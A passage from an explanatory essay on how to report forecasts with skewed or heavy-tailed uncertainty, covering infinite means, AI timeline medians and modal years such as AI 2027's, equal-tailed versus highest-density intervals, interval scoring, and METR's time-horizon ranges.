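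That threshold looks like a mistake, because it applies to the exponent of the probability density, and Nordhaus estimated the exponent of the cumulative probability, which is one higher for the same distribution. The average is therefore infinite once risk aversion reaches the estimated exponent. For the full set of disasters this changes little, since the exponent of 4.22 is well above the 2 that Weitzman suggests for η. But for the worst disasters the exponent is only 0.36 above 2, which is about half a standard error. Even with almost six decades of data from most of the world, the answer depends on a handful of related observations, since the most extreme ones all come from one country, Liberia.

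Nordhaus points out that there can still be a clear best policy even if the expected loss is infinite. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, for example, they don't affect which asteroid policy to choose. The same could be true for the fraud firm. Suppose the system it is considering cuts losses by 30%, but only on the first $100 million. The mean loss is $16.5 million with the lognormal tail, $40.7 million with a Pareto exponent of 1.1 and infinite with an exponent of 1, but the expected savings are $4.8 million, $4.9 million and $5 million. A modeller who finds that the mean harm is unstable should therefore repeat the checks on the difference between the options.

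Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a climate catastrophe, but argues that the result still depends on how a modeller thins or cuts the tail. He points out that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the same type of utility function that Nordhaus criticises. The model also estimates damage from extreme heat by extending a curve fitted to damage at low temperatures. Many curves fit the low temperatures equally well, and some imply much stricter limits on emissions. Weitzman advises economists to show results under many assumptions about extremes and to respect any conclusion that holds under all of them.

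Nordhaus seems to be right that an infinite mean depends on strong assumptions. But Weitzman's narrower claim matters more to someone choosing a headline number, because a finite mean can still be arbitrary.

### Economic models in which growth can explode

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy can have the same problem. If AI systems do research, the research may raise productivity, and the extra output can pay for more AI. In some models this feedback leads to hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with output fast enough that output becomes infinite in a finite time.

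A toy model shows how this affects a mean. Output starts at 1, and its growth rate is always g times its current level. After t years, output is 1/(1 − gt). If g is 2%, growth starts at 2% a year, output doubles in 25 years, and the formula reaches infinity after 50.

If g is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 4%, then after 25 years gt is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the chance that output is more than x times its starting level is 1/x. The median forecast is that output doubles. There is a 5% chance that it grows more than 20-fold and a 1% chance that it grows more than 100-fold. This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, so the mean is infinite, although no value of g in the range looks extreme. After 20 years, the median is 1.67 times the starting level and the mean is only 2 times, so a 20-year forecast would give little sign that the mean becomes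 infinite five years later.

Real output can't become infinite, so a modeller would have to add a limit. The mean after 25 years is then 1 + ln(limit), which is 5.6 if output can't exceed 100 times its starting level and 10.2 if it can't exceed 10,000 times. The headline number would depend on a guess about the physical limits of a future economy.

Epoch AI avoided this problem in *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI investment, automation and economic growth affect one another. In GATE, AI raises output by doing tasks that people used to do, but it has no effect on total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital). The paper explains that including this effect would often produce hyperbolic growth and unlimited consumption, which are hard to handle in a model that maximises people's welfare. Modellers would probably also have to add limits on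 energy, heat and raw materials. The paper acknowledges that leaving the effect out may make GATE's estimates much too conservative.

GATE's results are conditional on one kind of explosive growth not happening. That is a reasonable way to build a model that runs, but it excludes the outcomes most likely to dominate the mean. Someone who averaged thousands of GATE runs and measured how much of the mean came from the top 5% could therefore find a reassuringly small share.

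GATE also lets users set its parameters to their median, 5th percentile or 95th percentile values. Each setting produces a plug-in run, so the median setting doesn't necessarily give median growth, and none of the settings gives mean growth.

### What to report when a mean fails

There is no accepted limit on how much of a mean may come from the tail. A sensible standard is that the mean fails if different tails fit the evidence but would lead to different decisions. A modeller then has several options, each with a drawback for readers.

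One option is to report a capped mean. If the fraud firm's tail has an exponent of 1.1, it could report an expected loss of $21.4 million, counting any loss above $1 billion as exactly $1 billion. This works best when the cap has a real basis, such as the limit on an insurance policy. Capped means can still be added together. The chance of a loss above $1 billion is only about 1 in 500, but the cap removes $19.3 million, nearly half of the full mean. Readers won't know this unless the modeller also reports the full mean or says how the capped mean changes as the cap rises.

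Another approach is to give a separate mean for each scenario. A growth modeller might put the chance of explosive growth at 10%, and expect output to triple on average without it and to grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold with it. The overall mean could be anything from 5.7 to 303, so readers learn much more from the separate figures. But they may remember only the tripling, or treat the two scenarios as equally likely. The modeller also has to decide where one scenario ends and the next begins, and the mean within the explosive scenario may be as unstable as the original one.

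The modeller could instead use the median as the headline number and add the probability of a very bad outcome. The fraud firm would then report a median loss of $10 million and a 5% chance of losing more than $51.8 million. These figures are the same for every tail in the tail-swap table, so they are much easier to defend than any of the means. For the same reason, a reader can't tell from them whether the expected loss is $16.1 million or $40.7 million.

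Finally, the modeller can leave the mean out of the headline and show how it varies with the tail, much as Weitzman recommends. This is the most candid option when the evidence can't narrow down the exponent. But it may make a forecast seem useless when the decision is easy, as it is for the firm that can buy the system for $4 million. And an official who needs one number for a cost-benefit table will still enter something, perhaps the median or zero.

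## Why AI timeline models report medians

Timeline modellers seldom report a mean, so they seldom have to deal with an unstable one. METR and AI Futures Project both put a median date first. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* reports that Epoch AI, the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a large survey of AI researchers do the same. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can.) The essay's author first assumed that someone with "a two-year timeline" was giving a mean, then noticed that many forecasts have no mean.

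### Averaging dates

Calculating a mean date requires a date for every possible future, but a future in which the event never happens has none. A disaster might end AI research for good, or governments might ban AGI permanently. Suppose a modeller gives such futures a 5% chance. Counting "never" as infinitely late makes the mean infinite. The modeller could instead stop every simulation in 2200 and enter 2200 for the futures where the event hasn't happened, but stopping in 2500 would make the mean 15 years later. Calculating the median only requires placing those futures last in the sorted list, so the median is finite as long as the chance of "never" is below one half.

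The modeller could also average only the futures in which the event happens, which the essay calls the conditional mean. Late dates can dominate this average, because an arrival date can't be earlier than today but can be centuries away. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland's view in 2021 was roughly that transformative AI had a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 (his median) and a two-thirds chance by 2100. To give a mean, he would also have needed an opinion about the remaining third of the probability.

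Suppose AI is certain to arrive eventually, with a two-thirds chance of arriving before 2100, and the arrival dates before 2100 average 2055. The overall mean is then 2080 if the later dates average 2130, but 2170 if they average 2400. Nobody has much evidence about which average is closer to the truth, and hardly any decision made today depends on it.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an extreme example from a 2023 survey. The organisers asked AI researchers how many years it would be until there was an even chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 because a few people gave enormous numbers.

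Nor is there a budget that would require a mean, since nobody adds up arrival dates.

### Even odds by a given year

A median date is easy to explain as a bet. Someone whose median is the end of 2030 should be willing to take either side of an even bet on arrival by then.

A median is also easier than a mean to estimate from partial statements. AI Futures Project has traced how the views of Lifland and of Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director, changed over several years. It used medians because it has more records of them than of any other statistic. Some of the early figures are guesses. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which the project reads as a median of about 2070. In early 2020 he raised this to 40%, which it reads as about 2050. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, those statements would imply medians of about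 2061 and 2047. The first conversion could therefore easily be off by a decade, but a mean would depend even more on what he thought about the distant future.

Medians also let readers track how opinion has changed. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report on when transformative AI might arrive. She estimated how much computing power it would need by comparing it with "biological anchors" such as the human brain and evolution, and her median was about 2050. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. This statement describes what one line of evidence would imply and isn't her median, so comparing it with the 2020 estimate doesn't show that her forecast moved by more than two decades.

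### Three dates from one model

The AI Futures Project distinguishes three dates for each milestone: the modal year, the median arrival date, and the arrival date from a single model run with every parameter set to its median.

A small model that AI Futures Project published in August 2026 shows how these dates can differ. It forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The model tracks coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. That is 21 months, so the date with median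 parameters is May 2028.

Now suppose that only the doubling time is uncertain, and that it is lognormal with a made-up log standard deviation of 0.8. There is then a 90% chance that the doubling time is between 1.3 and 18.6 months.

| Statistic | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | April 2027 |
| Modal year | 2027 (35% chance, compared with 27% for 2028) |
| Median | May 2028 |
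| Date with median parameters | May 2028 |
| Mean | January 2029 |
| 90th percentile | July 2031 |

The same forecast could therefore produce a headline of 2027 (the mode), 2028 (the median) or 2029 (the mean). They fall in this order because the forecast has a long tail of late dates. The median equals the date the model gives with median parameters, because a longer doubling time always means a later arrival.

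That match can fail in a model with more uncertain inputs, as in the earlier example of a milestone that needs both chips and a research breakthrough. It can also fail with a yes-or-no input. Suppose there is a 45% chance that AI progress speeds up by itself, in which case a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030. Otherwise, it is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2030 and the start of 2040. The median of the yes-or-no input is "no", so the plug-in run leaves out the faster route and gives the start of 2035. The median of the simulations is late 2030, more than four years earlier, and the most likely years are 2027 to 2029.

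This is why the project warns that the two dates can differ significantly, though they don't always. In the project's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), one simple method gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it accounts for uncertainty in the parameters. Readers can still confuse the two. In January 2026, visitors to the project's model website first saw a date based on Lifland's median parameters, and several newspapers compared it with the modal year of an older forecast.

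The forecasters also adjust the model's results. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's. His median for TED-AI, the project's name for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which it treats as AGI, was 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model made the final progress toward TED-AI too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. These adjusted forecasts have a mode and a median, but no date calculated by setting every parameter to its median, because no single model produced them.

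### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's latest medians

The project has changed its forecasts several times since 2025 and has also changed which milestone it emphasises. The newest forecasts focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
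|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April 2026 row partly reflects a change of view. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier from late 2029, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's moved earlier from early 2032. But the January and April rows differ mostly because they use different milestones, and an AI that can take over coding should arrive well before one that outperforms every expert. The November forecast gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending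 on the forecaster.

The main reason for the November change was a METR report on the AI developer Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the probability of an effect that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

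Most of the simple methods of extending the trend put the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027, and one based on Anthropic employees' own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match a smaller effect of 1.2 in May.

Several of these methods depend on METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence in their report as proprietary. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real research than the forecasts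 imply. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than in the project's earlier scenario.

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That seems a reasonable response to a report whose central evidence outsiders can't check. The November medians are also based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so anyone who expects a pause would need later dates.

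### Why AI 2027 used a modal year

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a detailed story about how AI could develop. In it, AI agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, pass human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. But when the story came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

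*AI 2027* took its date from Kokotajlo's forecast when the project began. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median at the time. That median was 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, when the draft was nearly finished, mainly because of modelling by Lifland and a colleague. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the co-authors, says they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year.

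A story needs one course of events, so a likely one is a natural choice. Lifland describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail. A vague story is more likely to come true, but a specific one lets people work through the consequences, even if events probably won't follow it exactly.

Critics think the choice was misleading. Most people will read a year in a title as a prediction, and if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, they may dismiss the authors and the warning. A story set in 2029 or 2030 would have been closer to the authors' medians and stayed relevant longer. One of the authors has replied that using a mode is fair if the writers are open about it and the date falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of their forecast. Another defence is that people should hear about a serious danger that could come very soon, even if it will probably come later.

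AI 2027 only partly met the first condition. The launch post has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but AI Futures Project later acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and it added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the story's foreword. The story almost certainly met the second condition for Kokotajlo, whose median was only a year later than 2027. The date was more extreme for Lifland. By the end of 2025, his 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was mid-2027, and the superintelligence in the story comes later than that. A story with the same dates would have failed the test on his forecast at that time.

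A scenario writer who always chooses the most likely next event can also end up with a date much earlier than the mode. Suppose AI has to pass through five stages, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking 3 months and a 40% chance of taking 12. The most likely length for every stage is 3 months, so the writer's scenario takes 15 months. But the chance that all five stages are quick is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The most likely outcome is that two of them are slow, which makes the total 33 months, also the median and the mean. To reach the modal date, the writer would have to include two delays, even though each stage is more likely to be quick.

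### Planning around a median date

An even-odds date is too late for anyone who has to be ready in time, who needs a low quantile instead.

A forecast can also change in important ways without much effect on its median. In August 2026, using the settings of Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. AI Futures Project reports that he found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. His median stayed before 2030, but the chance of no Automated Coder by 2035 rose from just over 10% to 20%. That nearly doubles the expected benefit of grants that can succeed only if people are still needed for coding in 2035.

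Two forecasters can also have medians on opposite sides of a deadline even when both forecasts justify the same plan. One who gives TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 has a median in 2028 or later, and one who gives it a 65% chance has a median before 2028. A government that would suffer badly from being unprepared should prepare for TED-AI to arrive before 2028, whichever forecaster it believes.

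Zvi similarly thinks a plan is bad if it would take too long if AI arrived in 2027, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback for a later arrival. Testing a plan this way requires both an early and a late arrival date, which a median alone doesn't provide.

Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argues for communicating broad timelines. He thinks admitting uncertainty is honest and that many audiences appreciate it. Scientists often stay silent until their evidence is strong, but he thinks they should share partial evidence here because the stakes are high and policymakers need it. He suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out advanced AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is short enough to say in conversation, and people would learn that AI could arrive early without being promised that it will.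 But "can't rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 30% chance, and an agency deciding whether to be ready by 2030 needs a numerical probability.

Adamczewski recommends giving two dates, each with a probability. In his analysis of the 2023 survey, AI researchers thought there was a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. He urges people not to reduce this to the median year, 2073. Someone who heard only "2073" might overlook the 20% chance by 2048 and think that preparations could wait for decades.

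The survey's dates are now much later than those of the AI Futures forecasters, but the format works for any forecast. With the made-up spread for the doubling time, the small coding model gives a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by July 2027 and an 80% chance by February 2030. Adamczewski would call an Automated Coder by July 2027 "unlikely". An agency for which being ready too late is nine times as bad as being ready too early, as in the earlier example, should be ready by April 2027.

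## Choosing the range to print beside the headline

Adamczewski's range runs from 2048 to 2103, with a 20% chance of an earlier date and a 20% chance of a later one. A range with the same probability below it as above it is an equal-tailed interval. Lifland's range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, is another. The main alternative is the highest-density interval, the shortest set of values that holds a stated probability. A modeller can correctly call either one a "90% range", but for a skewed forecast the two can look very different. Central banks' fan charts and the ranges in climate assessments raise the same issue.

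### Computing both ranges from a simulation

The 90% equal-tailed interval from 10,000 simulated results runs from the 500th to the 9,500th when they are sorted from lowest to highest. For the fraud forecast with a median of $10 million and s = 1, this interval is $1.9 million to $51.8 million.

If the forecast has a single peak, the highest-density interval comes from the same sorted list. The computer measures the distance from the 1st result to the 9,000th, from the 2nd to the 9,001st, and so on, and keeps the shortest of these 1,001 ranges. For the fraud forecast, the shortest range will be roughly $0.37 million to $36.1 million.

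A lognormal forecast also has a formula. The density in dollars is the bell curve divided by the loss, and dividing e^(−z²/2) by e^(sz) gives a multiple of e^(−(z+s)²/2), which is symmetric around z = −s. The density must be the same at both limits, so they lie at −s − d and −s + d, where

Φ(d − s) − Φ(−d − s) = 0.9.

When s = 1, d is 2.28.

| 90% range | Limits ($m) | Width ($m) | Chance of a lower loss | Chance of a higher loss |
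|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 1.9 to 51.8 | 49.9 | 5% | 5% |
| Highest-density | 0.37 to 36.1 | 35.7 | 0.05% | 9.95% |

The lower limit of the highest-density interval is hard to estimate precisely by simulation, because only about five of the 10,000 results fall below it. A range that starts at $0.56 million instead is less than 1% wider, so the limit will vary between simulations. The guide to bayestestR, a statistics package that computes both types, recommends the equivalent of at least 10,000 independent draws for a 95% range.

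A forecast with several peaks needs a more general definition, which the statistician Rob Hyndman gave in 1996. Scrucca's *Highest Density Region (HDR) Levels* restates it as the set of values whose density is at least f, where f is the highest level at which the set still holds the stated probability. The software estimates a smooth density curve from the simulated results and looks up the density at each result. It then sets f so that 90% of the results have a density above it. Hyndman's software can transform the data first, so that the curve for a quantity like a loss doesn't extend into negative values.

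### The case for highest density

Hyndman, quoted in SAS (2016), says highest-density regions are "often the most appropriate subset to use to summarize a probability distribution". They are appealing because every value inside is at least as likely as every value outside. The equal-tailed interval lacks this property. It excludes a fraud loss of $1.5 million and includes one of $50 million, although the probability per dollar is about 20 times higher at $1.5 million.

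An equal-tailed interval can even exclude the mode, which is the most likely value. For a lognormal forecast, the 90% interval excludes it when s is above 1.645. With s = 2, the mode of the fraud forecast is $0.18 million, but the interval starts at $0.37 million.

John Kruschke's *Why to use highest density intervals instead of equal tailed intervals* (2012) responds to a reader whose data on bed sores gave many hospitals with no cases a range that started above zero. Kruschke illustrates the cause with a coin that lands tails ten times out of ten. If every chance of heads was equally plausible beforehand, the most likely value afterwards is zero. The 95% highest-density interval for the chance of heads is 0 to 23.8%, while the equal-tailed interval is 0.2% to 28.5%. The same calculation applies to an AI system that passes ten safety tests without a failure, and it would be odd to report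 the equal-tailed interval, which would appear to rule out a failure rate of zero.

Kruschke is right about this case, but a modeller can fix the problem without switching to highest-density intervals. When the density is highest at zero and falls steadily from there, the 95% highest-density interval runs from zero to the 95th percentile. The modeller can print that percentile as an upper limit ("a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 23.8%"), which also makes clear that the remaining 5% lies above it.

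### What a shorter range leaves out

The highest-density interval is shorter because it leaves out the sparse right-hand tail, but for losses that tail is usually what worries readers. The fraud firm has a 5.4% chance of losing more than $50 million, which would breach the terms of its bank loan. The $50 million threshold is inside the equal-tailed interval but well outside the highest-density one, so a director who saw only the highest-density interval might assume that a breach was hardly worth considering.

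The "90%" label makes this worse, because many readers will assume that the range leaves 5% at each end, when the chance of a loss above $36.1 million is almost 10%. An 80% equal-tailed interval for the same forecast runs from $2.8 million to $36 million, so its upper limit is practically the same as that of the 90% range.

With more skew, the lower limit also stops being useful. When s = 2, the highest-density interval runs from about $260 to $130 million.

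### Changing the scale

The fraud forecast is a symmetric bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so its highest-density interval there is the same as its equal-tailed interval. Using the same forecast and the same definition, a modeller who works with the logarithm of the loss and converts back to dollars will report $1.9 million to $51.8 million, while one who works in dollars will report $0.37 million to $36.1 million.

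This matters more for quantities that people express in several ways. In the small coding model, the doubling time of AI's coding uplift (minus 1) has a median of five months and a log standard deviation of 0.8. Here are the 90% ranges for the doubling time in months, calculated from either months per doubling or doublings per year.

| Calculated in | Equal-tailed | Highest-density |
|---|---|---|
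| Months per doubling | 1.3 to 18.6 | 0.5 to 14.1 |
| Doublings per year | 1.3 to 18.6 | 1.8 to 50.6 |

The highest-density interval leaves out slow progress in the first row and fast progress in the second. The equal-tailed interval stays the same because its limits are percentiles.

A commenter on Kruschke's post makes the same objection using electrical resistivity and conductivity. Kruschke replies with a passage from his textbook, where he concedes the point but argues that most quantities have a natural scale, such as the scale of the data. That is a fair answer for next year's losses in dollars, but it is less convincing for rates of AI progress, where neither months per doubling nor doublings per year is the natural scale.

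### Forecasts with two peaks

A highest-density region can split into pieces. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods will reach a milestone, in which case its date follows a bell curve centered on 2030 with a standard deviation of one year. Otherwise it needs a new approach, and its date follows a bell curve centered on 2046 with a standard deviation of four years. The 90% equal-tailed interval runs from late 2028 to early 2051. The 90% highest-density region has two parts, from late 2027 to early 2032 and from mid-2040 to mid-2051. The gap of more than eight years between them has only about a 5% chance of containing the date.

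The highest-density region is most useful here, because the equal-tailed interval doesn't show that arrival in 2036 is so unlikely. Software has to be able to return more than one range, as in Hyndman's *Table of Highest Density Regions*, which lists each piece in its own row. The sliding window can only find a single range, so it would miss the split. A headline is usually clearer, though, if it names the two scenarios and gives each a probability and an equal-tailed interval, because readers then learn why there are two pieces as well as where they are.

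### When the mean is outside the range

A mean can lie outside the range printed beside it. A lognormal forecast has its mean at z = s/2 and its 95th percentile at z = 1.645, so the mean is above the 90% equal-tailed interval when s exceeds 3.29. The 95th percentile is then at least 50,000 times the 5th. The mean is above the 90% highest-density interval when s exceeds about 2.56. It is above the range that covers the middle half of outcomes when s exceeds only 1.35, which is why the means in SaferAI's cyber risk charts could lie above their error bars.

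With s = 3.5, the fraud forecast has a 90% equal-tailed interval of $32,000 to $3.2 billion and a mean of $4.6 billion. About 97% of that mean comes from the top 5% of outcomes, which lie above the interval.

The mean can fall outside the 90% interval even when the forecast is less uncertain overall. If the fraud forecast has s = 1 up to the 95th percentile, $51.8 million, and a Pareto tail above it, the mean exceeds that percentile whenever the tail exponent is below about 1.07. The same can happen when an outcome is usually zero. The misalignment project had no effect in over 99.6% of simulations, so its 90% equal-tailed interval is zero to zero, and any nonzero mean falls outside it.

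In these cases the modeller should print the median with the range, because both describe where the outcome will probably fall. The mean can go on a separate line with the chance of exceeding it. For the forecast with s = 3.5, that line would give an expected loss of $4.6 billion, with a 4% chance of losing more. Adding the 99th percentile, $34 billion, would show readers why the mean is so large. Widening the range until it includes the mean is a poor solution because the range would then cover a different probability for every forecast. The modeller should also run the tail checks on a mean this far out before printing it.

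### Scoring a range after the event

Someone who collects ranges from several forecasters needs a way to compare them once the outcome is known. Counting how often the outcome falls inside isn't enough, because a forecaster can give an enormous range nine times out of ten, a tiny one the tenth time, and be right about 90% of the time. The usual solution is the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. The score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. For a 90% range from a to b and an outcome y, it is

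- b − a if y is inside the range
- b − a + 20(a − y) if y is below it
- b − a + 20(y − b) if y is above it.

The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability outside the range, here 2/0.1. Raising the upper limit by a dollar adds a dollar to the width and reduces the penalty by $20 if the outcome is above the range. These effects cancel on average when the chance of being above is 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles.

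Here is how four ranges would do on average if fraud losses really followed the forecast with s = 1.

| Reported range ($m) | Width | Average penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 to 51.8 (90% equal-tailed) | 49.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| 0.37 to 36.1 (90% highest-density) | 35.7 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| 5 to 20 (too narrow) | 15.0 | 116.5 | 131.5 |
| 0.76 to 131 (too wide) | 130.7 | 5.8 | 136.5 |

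A forecaster who honestly reports the highest-density interval scores worse than one who reports the equal-tailed interval, even though they agree completely about the losses. Anyone using this score should therefore ask for percentiles.

If the tail of AI losses is so heavy that the mean is infinite, every range has an infinite average score, so the average can't show which range is better. The organiser can instead apply the score to the logarithms of the losses and the range's limits, and the best limits will still be the 5th and 95th percentiles.

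### Which ranges forecasters can be rewarded for reporting

A different score would not necessarily solve the problem for highest-density ranges. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) investigates which types of range are elicitable, meaning that some score makes honest reporting the only best strategy. Equal-tailed intervals are elicitable, and many scores work for them. Apart from trivial variations, the interval score is the only one of these that treats misses above and below alike and does not change when the same amount is added to every figure.

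The shortest interval, which is the same as the highest-density interval when there is one peak, is not elicitable for many realistic sets of forecasts. One of their examples shows why. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that a loss will be between 0 and 1, with all values in that range equally likely, and a 10% chance that it will be between 2 and 5. Bob agrees about the 10% but spreads his 90% evenly from 0 to 2. Ann's shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 and Bob's is 0 to 2. Carol gives Bob's view a one-in-a-million chance of being right and otherwise agrees with Ann. She therefore puts slightly less than 90% on the range from 0 to 1, so her shortest 90% interval is 0 to 2.

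A score that worked would have to give Ann a definite reason to prefer the range from 0 to 1. If Carol's doubt is small enough, her expected score is so close to Ann's that she must prefer that range too, and she will report the wrong one. The proof doesn't cover every family of forecasts. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a working score exists for mixtures of bell curves, which include the two-peaked forecast above.

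Another option is the modal interval, which has a fixed width and is placed where it holds the most probability. For the fraud forecast, the best range $20 million wide is $0.7 million to $20.7 million, which holds 76% of the probability. This type of interval is elicitable, and essentially only the all-or-nothing score works for it. It would suit an agency that can afford to keep a response team on standby for exactly two years and needs to choose which two years to cover.

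Brehmer and Gneiting prefer equal-tailed intervals to shortest ones, partly because of these results and partly because percentiles are easy to understand and remain valid after a change of scale. They warn that counts need more care. If the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 incidents are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, then "1 to 2" and "0 to 3" are both valid 80% equal-tailed intervals, although the second is certain to contain the actual count.

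Elicitability matters less when a modeller simply publishes a model's output, because readers can check the calculation. The other advantages of equal tails still seem strong enough to make them the default for AI forecasts, which are often skewed and which people often convert into other units.

### METR's range for Claude Mythos Preview

A published AI estimate shows how much a range depends on how it was made. METR measures an AI model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

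METR gets its ranges by resampling its own tests (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). It draws families of similar tasks at random, then tasks within each family, then the model's attempts at each task. It fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer, reads off the horizon, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for another model, Claude Opus 4.5. It explains that 2.5% of resamples would fall below the lower figure, which means the ranges are equal-tailed.

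The range for Mythos is lopsided because the tests contain few tasks hard enough to show where the model starts to fail. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30, so the upper limit of 55 hours comes from extrapolating the fitted curve. The same thing happened with Claude Opus 4.6, for which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 12 hours and a range of 5 to 66 hours.

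For Mythos, METR's equal-tailed interval is a better choice than a highest-density interval. If the resampled horizons were lognormal, with the published limits as their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, the 95% highest-density interval would be about 6 to 48 hours. Both limits would be lower than the published ones, even though the main problem is that METR can't rule out a much higher horizon. The highest-density interval would also depend on whether METR calculated it in hours or on the logarithmic scale of its best-known chart.

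The 95% range leaves out some sources of error, and this is a bigger problem than the type of interval. The range does reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite, which METR (2026), in a later note, considers the largest source of uncertainty. But it doesn't cover the choice of curve, and reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. It also doesn't cover errors in the human times. Correcting for those might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

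METR finds that reasonable choices of method generally give estimates within its ranges. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found exceptions among weaker models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. When it allowed the difficulty of tasks to rise unevenly with their length, some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% ranges. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that including uncertainty in the human times widens the ranges by 14%, and that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

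Readers also can't compare two models by checking whether their ranges overlap. Kwa and colleagues point out that an easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so the errors are largely correlated. The comparison between models and the trend over time are therefore both more certain than the individual ranges suggest. In their 2025 data, horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240.

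*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will complete tasks that take a person a week, a month or a year. It also prints an equal-tailed interval, the 5th to 95th percentiles of 10,000 resamples, but it resamples the AI models instead of the tasks. Its range therefore leaves out the uncertainty that METR considers the largest. A modeller who prints either kind of range should name the two percentiles and say what the simulation varied.

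## What central banks and the IPCC report as their central estimate

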